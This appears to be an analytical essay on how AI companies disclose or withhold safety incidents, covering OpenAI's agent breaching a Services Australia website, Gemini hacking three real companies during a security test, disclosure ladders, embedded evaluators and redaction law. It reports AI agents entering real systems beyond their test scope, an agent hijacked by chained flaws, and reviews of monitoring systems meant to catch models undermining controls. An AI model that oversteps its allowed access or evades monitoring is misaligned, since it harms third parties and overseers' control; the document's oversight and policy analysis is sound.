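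Services Australia also wanted to keep the incident quiet. On 18 September its head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". His team was still checking how far the agent had got, which is a reasonable security concern. But government staff were also worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready, so McDonald's motives may have been mixed too. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the whole three months of public silence.

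The best evidence against deliberate concealment is that OpenAI reported the breach at all. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered it otherwise. KBC also reports that OpenAI alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and that Kwon said the company would support a mandatory reporting framework. Both are good signs, but they came after Albanese publicly criticised the company, when further secrecy would have been much riskier. Altman declined to appear at the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

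Later inquiries have not settled why OpenAI waited. The government's rapid review was about its own arrangements for handling such incidents, as the title of the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) shows. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that on 10 November the government accepted all of the review's recommendations and said it would require companies to report such incidents immediately. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The post also cites a Guardian report that the government did not release the review's findings. In early advice, a parliamentary committee recommended putting independent experts inside leading AI companies to report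 incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The delay in telling Services Australia doesn't look like restraint, because it doesn't seem to have protected anyone outside OpenAI. Carelessness explains it about as well as evasion does. A security team with an enormous backlog and no rule about when to contact a government might well take a month and then use the wrong inbox, but so might a company that hoped nobody important would notice. OpenAI's next serious incident should be more revealing, because Kwon has now said the company will notify those affected even before it fully understands what happened.

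### Google and the Gemini test

In May 2026 the security firm Irregular tested whether Google's Gemini model could break into the systems of a fictional company. Irregular had meant to keep the test offline, but the model had internet access by mistake and got into the systems of three real companies. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google did not tell the public until 18 September, about seven weeks later, when it confirmed the incident after a report in the Wall Street Journal.

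Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also thought its safety checks had worked as intended and didn't see the incident as a sign of the model acting against its training. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini had treated the websites as part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes her as saying that Google made sure the three companies knew and that it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing. A spokesperson said in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* that Google also notified authorities.

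Google said that the incident was too minor to announce, not that an announcement would help attackers or frighten the public. This can be a good reason, since no company can issue a statement about every small failure. The three companies that most needed the information also received it. But Adkins, as quoted, didn't say when, and a prompt warning would count for much more than one that came just before the newspaper report.

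Security is a good reason to withhold the companies' names, especially since Gemini had found publicly available login details for two of them. But it would not have helped an attacker to learn that Gemini had entered three real companies' systems during a test and then stopped.

That sentence would have helped legislators decide whether to regulate such testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular's tests, and the sentence would have shown that a fourth developer had had the same problem. A rule of announcing only incidents that cause damage leaves out near misses, which can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. It also lets the company whose model broke in decide whether there was any damage.

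Google's silence is puzzling because disclosure models imply that a company with a better finding than its rival should want to publish it. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini, unlike Anthropic's Claude, stopped when it detected that it was inside real companies' systems. Perhaps Google expected people to remember that Gemini had hacked three companies and forget that it had stopped. If so, Google kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, which is evasion even if the embarrassment would have been undeserved.

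Google also had a political incentive to keep quiet. The Irish Times reports that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic led Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that the companies pause development. Google escaped such attention until September, but this doesn't prove that it kept quiet for that reason. Its staff may have thought the incident didn't matter.

Google could make its explanation easier to believe by publishing its rule for deciding which incidents to announce, the date it adopted the rule, and the number of other incidents it has judged too minor to announce. If the rule predates the Gemini test and would have required an announcement had the model carried on, Google was probably following a policy rather than making an excuse.

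## Ways to check withheld information without publishing it

An AI company that can't safely publish a test result can still show it to an outsider, who tells the public whether it supports the company's claims. This is called third-party attestation, and the STREAM standard already gives credit for it. Its value depends on who chooses the outsider, what she sees and what she is allowed to say.

### A ladder and a review board

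Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes rules for researchers who want to withhold part of their evidence. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, has them place each item on one of four levels:

- **L0:** the public gets the item.
- **L1:** the public gets it with the dangerous parts blacked out.
- **L2:** vetted outsiders get it under agreed terms.
- **L3:** the researchers announce that the item exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

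He compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing routes private but publish how they ran their trials and what side effects they found.

With only the ladder, a company could put every awkward result at L3. Navaie warns that without a procedure, the exception for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". Each restriction therefore needs approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it still needs a named outsider if the research claims to reduce a catastrophic risk. If the company will use that claim to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing board that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

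The committee fills in and signs a five-part form:

1. Who could misuse the item, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is that, and how much harm would it do?
3. Would blacking out details, giving only averages or limiting access reduce the risk?
4. Which level applies?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will the committee reconsider?

A blank answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level, the review date, the kinds of item withheld and the names of those who signed. Anyone may appeal if they think the restriction is too broad or the committee wasn't independent enough, or if the review date has passed. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision.

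### One trial result, item by item

In a hypothetical trial, a company gives 60 novices a harmless laboratory exercise. Thirty use its model and 30 use only the internet. Six succeed with the model and two without it. The company wants to cite the trial when it argues that its new safeguards are strong enough for release, but its lawyers want to withhold everything except the sentence "we observed some uplift".

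Because the company will rely on the trial to justify a release, the case goes to the standing board. The first item is the size of the groups. A board member asks who could misuse the number 30, and nobody can think of anyone, so the first part of the form stays blank and the board refuses the restriction. The next item is a breakdown of the steps at which the model helped most. Here the form is easy to fill in, since somebody planning an attack would learn where to ask for help. The board ends up with this:

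| Item | Decision | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes and success rates | Publish | L0 |
| Description of the exercise | Publish with the materials blacked out | L1 |
| Steps at which the model helped most | Show to two vetted laboratories | L2 |
| Participants' conversations with the model | Hold until tests show that the new safeguards block such requests, and review in a year | L3 |

The public learns that 20% succeeded with the model and about 7% without it. Readers can see that with two fewer successes in the first group, the success rate would have doubled instead of tripled. If one of the laboratories notices that the company gave the AI group a better instructor, the laboratory can say so without naming any steps. If the year passes and the company does nothing, a biologist who reads the log can appeal.

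Navaie specifies what kinds of people must sit on the committee but not who appoints them, so a company could fill the seats with friends. He relies on members' signatures, because people are more careful when their names are on a decision. The log could also reveal alarming results, much as selective silence does, unless the board decides what it will publish before the trial begins. The ladder covers trade secrets, but the form's questions are only about misuse, and it isn't clear how a board should judge a secret that would help only a competitor.

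No company has tried this. Navaie tested the scoring system for his wider code of research practice on eight papers, which doesn't show how a review board would behave under pressure from a product launch. He does have some evidence that outside checks are rare, since none of the ten AI alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its central claim. He expects voluntary adoption to be difficult because a company that accepts the extra work alone loses time to rivals, and he suggests that conferences, funders or regulators require it.

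### How much evaluators tell the public

An outsider who sees only the items a company hands over may not know what to ask for. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend putting evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices, with the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The company would receive their full findings. The public could receive much less, and Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of reporting:

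| Public reporting | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing, including that a review took place | No public pressure to fix anything |
| Statement | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake a review for a pass |
| Summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limits and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| Detailed report | All of that, with methods, evidence and open questions | More sensitive material to argue over |

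They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could correct errors and black out narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because it dislikes them. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the removed information affects their conclusions.

Some agreements might also include an exit clause, which lets the company block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the review's purpose and dates. This could persuade a nervous company to take part. But if the company used the clause, readers would suspect the worst without being able to tell whether the evaluators had found a scandal or a trade secret.

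These terms have varied across METR's own reviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it saw unredacted internal documents, submitted written questions and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The companies had no right to approve the text itself, but METR removed some context without marking each place, according to Charnock and colleagues.

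METR and Redwood Research worked under even tighter terms when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers can't know how much is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness next time.

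### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, in a report carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

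Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies said they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. But a third person told Reuters that, to judge a risk, an evaluator sometimes needs information that the company regards as valuable intellectual property.

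Anthropic announced its arrangement a week later. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help "malicious actors" and some is commercially sensitive, such as information on computing power or training. Admitting the commercial reason is more candid than citing only security.

Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information, so readers will at least know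 when the two disagree.

METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

SecureBio, the evaluator with the weakest right to publish, is therefore working on the subject where outsiders can see least. The tighter restriction has an innocent explanation, since a careless sentence about biology could do more harm than one about monitoring software. NDTV also reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review. But the danger only justifies letting Anthropic veto hazardous passages, not the whole report. Anthropic could let SecureBio publish its overall verdict without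 seeking approval and keep control only of the details.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under.

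*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

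Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for a week. OpenAI declines to confirm this, and the logs don't show whether it happened. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim, but not what the claim was. That is better than saying nothing, although readers can't tell whether the claim concerns a trivial fault or a disaster.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that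 assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. This seems right, because the evaluators need approval to talk to most employees and can't read the company's messages. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to what Anthropic pledged, but nobody can properly judge either programme until the evaluators publish something the company would have preferred to keep private.

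### What the law lets companies black out

Each company negotiates its own contracts with evaluators, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a common rule for redactions in the safety documents that developers of the most powerful models must publish. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

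The duty to justify is useful because it should make companies separate attackers from competitors, which OpenAI did not do when it gave both reasons for its omissions about GPT-4. The qualification weakens it, since a company can claim that even the explanation is too dangerous to print. The state also doesn't automatically receive the text under the black boxes. The five-year rule keeps it available if the attorney general has some reason to ask. (A developer could add a cryptographic commitment to the full document, so that nobody could quietly change it in the meantime.)

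SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacted an alarming result might break this rule by calling the model harmless, but probably wouldn't by calling safety "a priority".

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and its redaction rules are broadly the same. Companies can redact text on similar grounds, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply yet.

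Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove material to keep their safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to explain each removal to the public. But the EU's AI Office receives the full versions, apart from anything that national security law requires a company to redact. In California, by contrast, readers should get a reason for each removal, although perhaps no official has seen what was removed. A better law would require companies to give the public those reasons and give a regulator the full documents.

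There seems to have been no public enforcement case over an improper redaction under any of these rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over how the company ran its models, not what it redacted. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, and accused the company of having a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

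### Reports to government and closed hearings

Officials receive some information that has no public version. Under SB 53, as Charnock and colleagues note, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of AI. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public knows that these summaries exist but learns very little about what they contain. Because the company writes the summary, an official who wants to challenge it needs to know enough to notice what was left out.

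Officials can learn more if they test a model themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which American and British government bodies examine its models and its safeguards against biological misuse. The American body found two flaws in an OpenAI agent and at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. After further study, its testers combined the flaws with another technique and took over the agent about half the time. A quick review would have judged the flaws harmless. The public knows about this because OpenAI chose to describe it, and a voluntary agreement generally leaves that choice with the company.

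OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Legislators can also hear sensitive evidence in private. A US Senate committee can vote to close a hearing when the evidence would reveal matters such as national security secrets or trade secrets. A closed hearing is a stronger check than the private briefing Amodei offered senators in 2023, because in a briefing the company largely decides what to present. At a hearing, the committee can call a critic to testify after the chief executive and ask both about the same result.

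However, secrecy rules can also stop people who hear withheld information from correcting false public statements about it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but couldn't explain why, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents that June. A committee that hears an AI company in private could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand what it will publish, such as who testified, what claim they discussed and whether the members thought the evidence supported it.

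### Employees and evaluators who speak up

Employees may see something that evaluators, officials and senators miss. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

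An engineer who sees that her employer has redacted an embarrassing result on "public safety" grounds can tell the attorney general without publishing anything dangerous. The attorney general can then ask for the full text, which the company had to keep. If she goes to a newspaper instead, SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover her, and neither the newspaper nor its readers can easily judge whether she is right without seeing the material.

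Embedded evaluators work for another organisation, so a law that protects a developer's employees may not cover them. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' contracts to preserve any whistleblowing rights they have, allow exceptions to confidentiality, and protect them from retaliation by the developer or their own employer. They also propose that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another independent body, and to a government body if those fail. They admit that companies may not accept the last step while assessments remain voluntary.

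### Access, box-ticking, leaks and trust

AI companies still choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be given access again. METR's and Redwood's researchers acknowledged thinking about this when they drafted their account of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz points to a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

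Rules about money and careers can help. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, refuse payments that depend on the outcome, rotate their staff and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for outside teams that try to refute prominent claims. None of these measures would give evaluators the right to enter a company's building, which bank examiners have. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, but the developer still hires the auditor. Having a regulator assign auditors would remove much of this conflict of interest, if the regulator could find enough qualified people.

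Review could also become a formality. A committee that regularly approves restrictions will probably start doing so quickly, and a standard form encourages standard answers. Navaie accepts this risk and proposes checking claims at random. If outsiders checked one claim in five, a company with ten hollow claims would have about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. The checkers would still have to be able to recognise a hollow claim, and a wealthy company could make one very convincing.

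Food hygiene and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same purpose. They would be harder to arrange at an AI company, where a visitor needs vetting, a company computer and somebody to explain the systems.

Companies are right that each additional reader could leak, but how much this matters depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows it has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 400 employees know, the chance of a leak is 86.5%, and adding six evaluators raises it to 86.9%. If only ten employees know, adding six evaluators raises it from 4.9% to 7.7%. Real secrets known to 400 people often last longer than this. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak objection to showing evaluators something that hundreds of staff can already open, and a better one when the item is a list of steps for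 making a weapon. Even then, one vetted specialist could read it on a company computer in a locked room.

Courts can also force the disclosure of confidential material. Charnock and colleagues describe how a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a break-in to its systems. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer that evaluators write nothing down, which would be bad for everyone else. Their contract with the company can at least require evaluators to warn it of such a demand and to ask the court to seal the sensitive parts.

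The hardest objection to answer seems to be that confidential checks require the public to trust one more group of experts. Someone who doesn't believe Anthropic may see no reason to believe METR. She already relies on strangers to inspect bridges and medicines, but each of those inspectors has a long record she can look up, while embedded evaluators have had only a few months to build one. Letting two evaluators with different funders and views examine the same evidence would help, particularly if both could publish their disagreements.

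Evaluators also help when they state the exact limits of what they know. After their summer review, METR and Redwood reported OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but said they had not verified the fixes.
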